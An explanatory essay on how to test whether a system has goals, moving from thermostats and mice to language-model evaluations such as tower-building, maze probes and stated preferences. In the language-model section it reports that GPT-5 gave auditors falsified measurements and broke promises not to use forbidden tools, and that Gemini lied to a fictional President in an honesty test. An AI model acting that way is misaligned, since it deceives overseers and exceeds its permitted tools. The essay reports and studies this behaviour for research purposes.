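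A mirror-image account, which reverses both the wants and the planner, exists however long the correct account is. For our thermostat, "it wants 20 degrees and chooses the better setting 99% of the time" needs 81 bits, and so does "it wants any temperature but 20 and chooses the worse setting 99% of the time". Orseau and colleagues' method also doesn't distinguish such accounts when a system has only two possible actions, because it averages over every error rate from 0 to 1 and so includes systems that nearly always do the wrong thing. We could exclude error rates above one half, but we would then be assuming something about the system's competence that the record doesn't contain.

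When two descriptions predict the same behavior, whether we need to choose between them depends on our purpose. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that if two scientific theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either. With preferences, the choice has consequences. We can predict a cat's behavior by assuming either that it wants mice and hunts well or that it hates mice and avoids them badly, but to please the cat we have to know which is true.

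### Assumptions that give an answer

The usual extra assumption is *noisy rationality*, the assumption that a system chooses better options more often than worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, a cat that keeps catching mice probably wants them, because a cat that hated mice would usually walk away. But the assumption leads to wrong conclusions when mistakes are systematic. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week because he misjudges the odds will seem to like owning lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising compromise that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic errors.

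Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find the smallest set of these assumptions that would be enough.

Kosoy's definition instead assumes that a system performs well on its own goal. This excludes the cat that hates mice. Kosoy conjectured that if a system scores highly enough on two different goals, the best behaviour for one must be nearly the best for the other. If so, mistaking one for the other would do little harm. Kosoy later thought that the formal statement was false, though some other version might still hold.

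We can also look at how a system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Both explanations predict the same move, although they attribute opposite goals to her.

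If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this helps only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. We would have to find out what each quantity responds to, for instance by changing Alice's cards while keeping Bob's behaviour the same, and seeing which quantities change.

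## Scoring a candidate goal and testing it in changed circumstances

Comparing description lengths tells us which of several descriptions is best. Often, though, we have one candidate goal and want to know how much of the behaviour it explains. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which before it sets off. We score "it wants the cheese" as follows.

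1. Write the goal as a utility function, say 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Imagine a range of noisy maximisers of that function. Each picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0 it picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the better option.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
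4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this noisy maximiser gives to the mouse's choices, and subtract what random guessing would get.

The noisy maximisers have this form because each is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. Modelling the mouse with one therefore assumes only what the mouse wants and how well it does.

If the mouse has two options and goes to the cheese with probability q, the best-fitting maximiser also does so with probability q, and the score is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2. If q = 0.9, the score is −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 = 0.368 nats. A *nat* is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

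| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.368 |
| Never | 0.693 |

Step 3 matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1, we would predict the choices of a perfect mouse with 88% confidence when getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, and with 98% confidence if we doubled both numbers. If we fit β instead, both versions give the same predictions.

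In the bottom half of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the highest score for wanting it. This is because MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to measure how unlikely it is that a system's results are an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always finding it. They mention that one could give a negative sign to any policy that does worse than chance. The signed version is better for judging goals, as the thermostat example will show.

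The score adds up over decisions, so a system that makes 20 two-way choices can reach 13.9 nats. This makes scores from tasks of different lengths hard to compare unless we divide each by its maximum. A system also scores zero for anything that its choices can't affect. For example, a weathercock points west whenever the wind comes from the west, but it scores zero for the goal of having a west wind.

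### Keeping the actions out of the goal

Suppose a second mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for wanting it. But if the goal can be about the mouse's own movements, "it wants to turn left" scores 0.693. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions, which is the trivial utility function again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the judge list the variables the goal may be about and leave the system's actions off the list.

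This helps only if nothing else on the list records the actions. If we include the mouse's final position, the second mouse scores 0.693 for wanting to be at the left end of the corridor. That could be a real goal, perhaps because its nest is there, but we can't tell from the score alone. Leaving a variable out can also hide a goal. If the mouse wants its nest and we list only the cheese, it scores zero. A low score therefore means that the listed variables provide little evidence of a goal.

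### Scoring a whole class of goals

If we don't know what a system might want, we can list the variables and take the highest score that any utility function over them achieves. For the cheese there are only three functions to try, because the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it or be indifferent. For longer lists, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a small neural network and train it to raise the score. This search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower limit on the highest score.

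A high score for a class means that some function in it predicts the behaviour well, but the system may not pursue that function, and a function outside the class may predict the behaviour better. Adding functions to a class can raise the highest score but never lower it, so a judge who uses a large class should also check how well arbitrary fixed rules score with that class.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. A policy starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves with random ones. When a tenth of the moves were random, the policy scored 2.4 for the reward that defined the task and 26.1 for the best function the search could find. With half the moves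 random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with nine tenths random both were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 is probably so low because a noisy maximiser makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than ones that lose little, whereas random moves are just as common beside a cliff as anywhere else.

In the other experiment, they made the task easier by adding more goal squares, and scored the best policy for each version.

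| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed at it, and the middle column mostly falls as the task gets easier. The last column stays high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. (In the first row the search did worse than the true reward, so it had evidently missed a better function.)

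So the highest-scoring goal was narrower than the one the policy was built to serve. We could tell the two apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the system heads for the others. Neither experiment included an arbitrary fixed rule, such as the randomly filled-in table that Shah gave as an example of behaviour without a goal, so we don't know how high such a rule would score.

### Policies that look worked out

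Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't start with a candidate goal. They ask whether a policy looks as if somebody got it by working out how to earn a reward. They generate policies in three ways:

- picking a policy at random
- picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it
- doing the same with a *sparse* reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere, so that a good policy has to look further ahead

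A policy's score is its probability under a more goal-directed method of producing policies divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier assigns an 80% probability to the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Trivial utility functions are less of a problem here because the ratio depends on how many reward functions a policy is optimal for. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some are optimal for many more than others. In 10,000 small random worlds, the best clue to a policy's origin was whether it chose to stay where it was. Policies that came from rewards did this less often and tended to keep more places within reach. A system that always stays put, like a rock, would therefore get a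 low score. So might a guard dog with good reason to stay at one gate, because its goal is unlike most randomly chosen goals.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2. For some copies the training signal came from a single token in each text, for others from ten tokens or from every token. A classifier using the copies' internal activations correctly ordered the three kinds by how sparse their training signal was, even on maths problems it hadn't been trained on. This is evidence that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but nobody has shown that the trace is a goal.

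### Changing what the actions do

All these scores describe behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might continue to predict behaviour when circumstances change.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

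Their example also uses a mouse, but this one is on ice. It steps left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it steps left, with probability 0.3. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, stepping right gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and stepping left gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the new ice, should start stepping left, whereas a mouse with a reflex to step towards the smell of cheese will carry on as before.

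The full procedure finds out which parts of a situation are decisions and which are goals:

1. List the variables. For each one, separate its value on a single occasion from the rule that produces it. For the mouse, these are the step it takes today and its policy. For the ice, they are whether the mouse slips today and how often it slips.
2. Change one item while holding all the others fixed, and see whether a further item responds. Do this for every pair. If the mouse's policy responds to how slippery the ice is, draw an arrow from the second to the first.
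3. To separate ends from means, cut the link to what comes later. If we hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it should stop adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means.
4. Remove the effects of the mouse's own steps. If its policy still responds to the changes, something other than the consequences of its steps explains the response.
5. Label as decisions the variables whose rules pass these checks, and as goals the variables they respond to for their own sake.

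Step 3 can distinguish a means from an end when the score can't. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's steps affect the cheese only through the mouse's position, the mouse must score at least as highly for wanting the position as for wanting the cheese. This helps an observer find evidence of a distant goal in what a system does about the near future, but it can also make a means look exactly like an end.

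Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer if several assumptions hold. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which no animal does. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot are working towards the same thing, the procedure labels them as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables we include. If we leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal.

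MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, later criticised the procedure with two new co-authors. The same facts about the mouse can be drawn with or without separate variables for the rules, and the procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included. It also gives a yes or no where a degree would be more useful. But MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their own score is that it doesn't cover changed circumstances, and they suggest computing it under interventions as a possible remedy.

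*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this definition, treating an agent as something that specifies a policy for every possible change to its environment. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a report. If the wind reading becomes unreliable, a capable system stops repeating "no wind" and works from the other readings or from how often it is windy. The paper extends its results to systems it doesn't regard as agents. Changing its answers to keep them accurate may therefore show only that a system understands how the world works, not that it wants to change anything in it.

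### Reversing the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. When the room drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent.

This breaks the tie between the goal description and the reflex, which no number of ordinary on/off decisions could do. The table shows which changes are useful.

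| Change | "It acts to keep the room at 20 degrees" | "On below 20 degrees, off otherwise" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window in winter | On more often | On more often |
| The sun warms the room to 22 degrees | Off | Off |
| The heater now cools | On when the room is too warm | On when the room is too cold |
| The boiler breaks, but the thermostat can also switch on an electric heater | Uses the electric heater | Keeps calling for the boiler |

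Opening a window doesn't test whether a thermostat has a goal or only a reflex, because both descriptions predict the same response, though people often cite that response as a sign of a goal. The last two tests do distinguish the two descriptions.

The reversed heater also shows why the score needs a sign. Suppose a thermostat makes the right decision 99% of the time with a normal heater, and so scores 0.637 nats per decision. With the reversed heater, it makes the wrong decision 99% of the time. The unsigned score is still 0.637, but the signed score falls to −0.637. Anyone computing the score under changed circumstances should therefore keep the same utility function and not allow a negative β to raise the score.

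The thermostat's designers would presumably have wired it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy generally won't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, but retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. We should test whether the trained policy adapts, because one that takes its recent history into account might detect that the room gets colder whenever the heater is on.

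The thermostat also shows that a question about its goal can have two true answers. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" reliably predicts what will happen in different weather or in another house, but not when the heater does something new.

### Compensating, and knowing when to stop

If a system's goal were the state it ends up in, it could never fail. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the main goal of every living thing would then be to die. They describe what goal-directed behaviour should look like from beginning to end.

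The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. If someone out walking finds a 50-euro note and bends down to pick it up, getting the note is the goal of bending down but not of the walk. The system should also compensate for disturbances, as a walker adjusts her balance in the wind, and try another way if the first is blocked. A thermostat compensates for an open window but has no other method to try.

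How the behaviour ends is at least as informative. A system with the goal should stop and turn to something else once it succeeds, and if it fails, it should adjust what it did, try something different or give up and pursue another goal. Repetition can be evidence for or against a goal. Someone who knocks on a door several times is trying to make somebody hear, but a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme isn't trying to get the clothes cleaner.

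We can test whether a system is pursuing a goal by achieving the goal for it and seeing whether it stops. Suppose a man sets out for a shop to buy ginger ale and meets a friend who gives him a bottle. If he wanted the drink, he will probably go home. A delivery robot that only follows a stored route will drive to the shop anyway. This test suits goals that can be completed, but not ongoing ones, such as a night watchman's goal of keeping watch or a cat's goal of staying warm.

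Barandiaran and Rama don't think stopping at the right moment is enough to show that a system has a real purpose, since a robot may halt because it has reached the end of its instructions. A robot that stops whenever the job is done, no matter who did it or how, is responding to more than that. Barandiaran and Rama also think real purposes belong to systems whose habits maintain one another, roughly as the organs of a body do. Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do can use their tests without accepting that view.

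### A machine that looks up its answers

Even a system that adapts perfectly might not do so through its own intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine stores these conversations. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness is the programmers'.

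Block argues that the same trick would work for a robot, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. So we can imagine a mechanical cat with a stored response to every sequence of sights and sounds that it could meet today. It would hunt mice, go round obstacles and change its tactics on ice. It would pass every test in this section, including the one that reverses the effects of its actions, as long as the programmers foresaw the reversal.

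Critics object that such a machine couldn't exist. Block considers a rough estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Another objection is that the machine fails once the test runs longer than an hour. Block answers that people have a limit too, since they can't keep up a conversation for 500 years.

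Block's reply is enough for his purpose, but someone judging a real system only needs to know whether it might be such a table. A table covering every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. If a small device responds well to a fair sample of those combinations, chosen by someone with no contact with its makers, it can't be looking them all up. A table is a serious possibility only when the test is short or its contents were easy to guess, which is a good reason to include changes the makers are unlikely to have thought of.

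In 2025 a critic raised a related complaint about John Wentworth's proposal to look for systems that make their surroundings look optimised. The critic doubted that we will ever understand goals through "as if" descriptions, which rely only on how a system turns inputs into outputs. In the critic's view, explaining what makes something look optimised is nearly the whole problem, and many formal accounts start from the mistaken assumption that a mind must consider every possible world. Real minds have limited resources and so must find useful abstractions, and the critic thought a theory should start from that fact. Another commenter was less worried, because ordinary learning methods seem to favour simple hypotheses by default.

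The complaint is strongest for circumstances we haven't tested. Two systems can respond identically to every change we try and differently to the next one, and no list of tests is complete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments in specially designed environments can in principle identify a system's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and the system behaves optimally and generalises perfectly. Evidence about a system's internal workings can help with the untested cases. MacDermott and colleagues agree that such evidence might hold up better in new circumstances, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

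### Values that depend on the context

The tests so far favour systems that want the same thing in every situation, but people want different things in different situations. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, calls a system *strongly coherent* if its goals never change and its decisions roughly maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks that no human or other animal is strongly coherent, and that their values are instead "contextual influences on decision making", which experience has strengthened in some situations and weakened in others.

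The essay's main evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love probably spread because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people value them for their own sake. Natural selection therefore produced several separate values rather than a single goal of having descendants.

One reply was that the two views are compatible. A system can be goal-directed because of values that become active in particular contexts. As it grows more consistent, these values conflict less often, without merging into a single utility function. DragonGod liked the reply but wasn't sure that "goal-directed" was still the right term, since the two kinds of system might behave very differently in extreme situations. Others pointed out that whatever decides which value applies in which context might itself count as a fixed goal.

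When testing, we can allow a goal to depend on context if the dependence itself is stable. Suppose an animal always chooses food over company in the morning and company over food in the evening. If we test whether it wants food, it scores zero, because it chooses food half the time. If we include the time of day among the goal's variables, it scores the full 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues allow this, and give the example of a system whose goal we can't properly describe without mentioning the instruction it receives.

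If we invent a new context for every choice, some rule will fit any behavior. Suppose we watch a system make 20 choices between two options, and a rule assigns one option to each context. If we named two contexts beforehand, only 4 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices would fit some rule perfectly, so a random chooser would pass about once in 262,000 tries. With ten contexts of two choices each, it would pass about once in 1,024 tries, and with 20 contexts it would always pass. A few contexts named in advance therefore weaken the test very little.

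So given DragonGod's objection, we can't require a system to pursue one thing in all circumstances, but we can still require that what it pursues in each circumstance be predictable. A person who is careful with money at the supermarket and generous at a party may be predictable. If she is generous at some parties and stingy at others, and we can explain the difference only after each party, we haven't found out what she values.

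### Fixing the range of circumstances beforehand

Every goal description fails in some circumstances. A hungry cat won't look for food under anaesthetic, which is not evidence about what it wants. But if we can set aside any failure after seeing it, no description can fail. Suppose a system responds at random to ten tests, each with two possible responses. Its chance of passing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If we can discard up to three failures afterwards, its chance of passing rises to 17%.

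The remedy is to write down, before the first test, which circumstances the claim covers.

**The test should include situations where the goal and its closest rival would lead to different behavior.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a substitute for the intended goal because the two rarely differ in the behavior they produce during training. The paper calls a situation *distinguishing* if the two lead to different behavior in it. If only 1% of situations are distinguishing, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. So we shouldn't only sample everyday situations. If a mouse has always found its cheese in the same corner, we should move the cheese and see whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

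We should check that the system can detect the change. The mouse on the ice, for example, needs to learn that the ice is different before it can adapt. We should decide how many trials it gets and look for separate evidence that it has noticed, such as slower or more careful steps. Otherwise someone can excuse any failure by saying that the system hadn't detected the change.

**The system must be able to do something about the change.** An ordinary thermostat with no connection to the electric heater can't fail the broken-boiler test, because it has nothing else to switch on.

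**Say how good is good enough.** The required score should be one that arbitrary fixed rules seldom reach in the same circumstances.

A report should include every case tested, even those outside the claimed range. If the thermostat's range was "any weather, with a heater that heats", its failure with the reversed heater doesn't refute the claim, but the report should still mention it.

Sometimes a failed test reveals a fair exception that nobody thought of. If a cat ignores its bowl once while somebody is vacuuming next door, the test still counts as a failure, but we can suggest that avoiding loud noise matters more to this cat than food. As with any other split between outcomes, we can accept the exception only if it also predicts new behaviour, such as hiding from thunder.

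## Applying the tests to language models

Suppose a company uses one language model for both sides of a practice negotiation over a used car. It instructs the model to play the seller in one chat and the buyer in the other. The seller pushes the price up and the buyer pushes it down. Whether the model "wants a high price" depends on where we draw the system boundary.

The system could be the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which are the same in both chats. It could also be the character the model plays, or an agent, meaning the model together with its instructions and any tools it can use, such as a web browser.

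| What we count as the system | How well "it wants a high price" predicts its choices | What would end the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No better than chance over the two chats | There is no such goal to end |
| The seller | Well, within one chat | The end of the chat, or a request to stop playing |
| The model with the seller's instructions and tools | Well, in every chat with those instructions | A change to the instructions |

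We could also say the weights have the goal of following whatever instructions they are given. That is a fair description, because we can read the instructions before we see the behaviour, but it gives no information about cars. Companies that build these systems also describe them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents, which is about completing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's, which is about a model deciding for itself how to proceed and which tools to use.

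To find out where a goal comes from, we can swap one part at a time. If the behaviour stays the same when we replace the model, the goal probably comes from the instructions. If it stays the same when we replace the instructions, the goal probably comes from the weights. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* has some evidence that both matter. GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or broke promises not to use forbidden tools. The goals in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. Another model, o3, deceived more often than GPT-5, so the weights mattered too.

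An agent on a long project needs all its steps to serve the same end, and it may manage this only because it keeps a to-do list. If someone rewrites the list, the agent may start working towards something else, as Otto might if someone rewrote his notebook. When an agent depends on its list in this way, the lasting goal belongs to the agent with its list rather than to the weights alone.

Language models drop some characters more readily than others. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, though it did when they showed it convincing evidence. The effect disappeared when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They also tried prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. In one, the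 model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it wrote the scene like a short story, with stage directions. Telling a model after a MASK prompt that it could stop roleplaying almost always made it drop the character.

The guard's goal is to deceive the President, but there is no President, and Gemini may only be writing fiction. Before we credit a model with a character's goal, we should at least check that the goal persists when we invite the model to stop role-playing.

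### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be fully using its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by comparing the model's result with the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. The paper defines goal-directedness as (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀), where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R* is the full-ability result.

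In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure a block any number of times. The measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm.

On average, two blocks picked at random from five make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the simulated towers average 17.2 cm and the model's real towers average 16.1 cm, the model gains 1.1 cm over random stacking out of a possible 2.2 cm, so it scores 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5.

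In one of the three other tasks, the model was told the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all the others, and the model wasn't told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

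Most models didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers to order but no better than other models at the larger task that included building. It therefore scored lower than some models with less ability.

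The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

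Everitt and colleagues restrict the goal to the one in the prompt and judge success by the towers, so a trivial utility function over the model's own actions can't earn a high score. They compare the models with random choice, and they rule out the explanation that models do worse because the text gets longer. But a fixed routine is harder to rule out than random choice. By a rough calculation, a program that measures every block once and stacks the two that look tallest would get more than four-fifths of the way from a random tower to the tallest possible one, and so would score above 0.8. To distinguish a model with the goal from this routine, we could vary how noisy the measurements are. A model with the goal should measure more often when the noise is worse and only once when there is none.

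A low score is ambiguous too. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and a model with that goal would skimp on measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing food.

A judge could also inflate the score by accident. If the prompt for the measuring task is confusing, the model does badly at it, which makes R* too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues revised their prompts to avoid this. But all their tasks use blocks, and they say that hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings would be better. They queried the models in March and April 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

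### Looking inside a model that finds its way

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how GPT-OSS-20B behaves and examines what happens inside the model. The model receives each maze as text and has to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls.

A smaller share of the model's moves were good as the mazes got bigger and denser. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against some simple rival explanations. For example, a model that tended to move down and to the right would do badly after the swap.

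The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a third maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it, though 100 pairs of runs are too few to establish a difference that small.

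The description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of the model's behaviour, and adding "and is drawn to keys" improves the prediction a little. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. We could test this by replacing the key with an equally useless object that isn't associated with progress, such as a spoon.

They examined the model's activations with *probes*, small programs trained to extract information from a network. One probe, trained to identify what was in each square of the maze, was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right 39% of the time on mazes where the first was right 76% of the time. The model therefore seems to have a rough map of the maze in a form that is hard to read.

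On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal.

That 58% is less impressive than it looks, because even a goal placed at random would account for about half of the model's wrong moves. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (87% against 82.5%, averaged over the maze sizes). The fit improves if we consider up to ten possible positions for the goal and for the model. But if a move counts as right whenever it is consistent with any of those positions, adding positions can only improve the fit, much as "anywhere but state 7" fits almost any system.

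Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, it got the first five moves exactly right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction, so guessing the same direction five times would easily beat it.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced its activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model receives the maze or just before it outputs its move. Replacing activations in single layers, at the places where the probe had found the map, had no effect. The researchers therefore know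 that the model contains the map, but have not yet shown that it uses the map to choose its moves.

### Preferences that a model states

We can also ask a model what it prefers instead of supplying a goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function fits models' stated choices across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models give more consistent answers, and concludes that they have emergent value systems rather than merely parroting opinions.

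Consistent preferences are strong evidence that a model isn't answering at random. Twenty outcomes form 1,140 groups of three, and tossing a coin for every pair would produce a circular preference in about 285 of them. Random answers would very rarely produce only a few.

But the test can't rule out some other explanations. The choices of a program that always picks the alphabetically first option fit a ranking perfectly, as do those of Shah's agent that picks actions by their names. A model that parroted a consistent person's opinions would be just as consistent, so it could pass too. Consistency alone therefore can't show which of the two possibilities that *Utility Engineering* sets out is correct.

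Rewording helps exclude some of these rivals. If we write "time off work" instead of "a holiday", the alphabetical program may change its answer, while a system that prefers holidays shouldn't. We should also show every pair in both orders. A program that always picks the first option will look perfectly consistent if we show each pair once, in the order of our list, but it will contradict itself on every pair if we show both orders. These tests restrict what a goal may be about, by requiring a preference to concern the outcome and not the sentence describing it.

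Asking the same question more than once can also reveal instability. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked several models the same questions from a set of AI safety tests. In one example, they asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4 about disconnecting the model, and it responded differently on nearly every try. A utility function fitted to one answer per question would have hidden this variation.

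A model also gives up nothing by stating a choice. In a small example of this problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring the blocks again expressed a preference for accuracy, but its behaviour showed that it preferred continuing the task.

We could test revealed preferences properly by adapting the economists' method. For example, we could give a coding agent 12 credits for each job, to divide between running tests and asking a reviewer, and change the two prices from job to job. We would compare the agent's efficiency index with those of random choosers, and rule out simple habits such as always spending half the credits on each. It would also help to limit how many tests are useful, since an agent that cares about working code should stop buying tests once more of them would provide no new information.

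### Whether mistakes point in one direction

If a model pursues the wrong goal, we might expect its mistakes to lead repeatedly to the same outcome, whereas they should lead to different ones if it has no steady goal. Hägele and colleagues measure this by splitting a model's error into *bias*, which comes from its average answer being wrong, and *variance*, which comes from its answers differing from one try to the next. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance.

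We can work this out for a question with four options where A is right. We write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance of the model's answers from the right answer. Bias² is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their average.

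| What the model answers over many tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

They tried three versions, including this one, and report similar results for all three. They tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 tries per question. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

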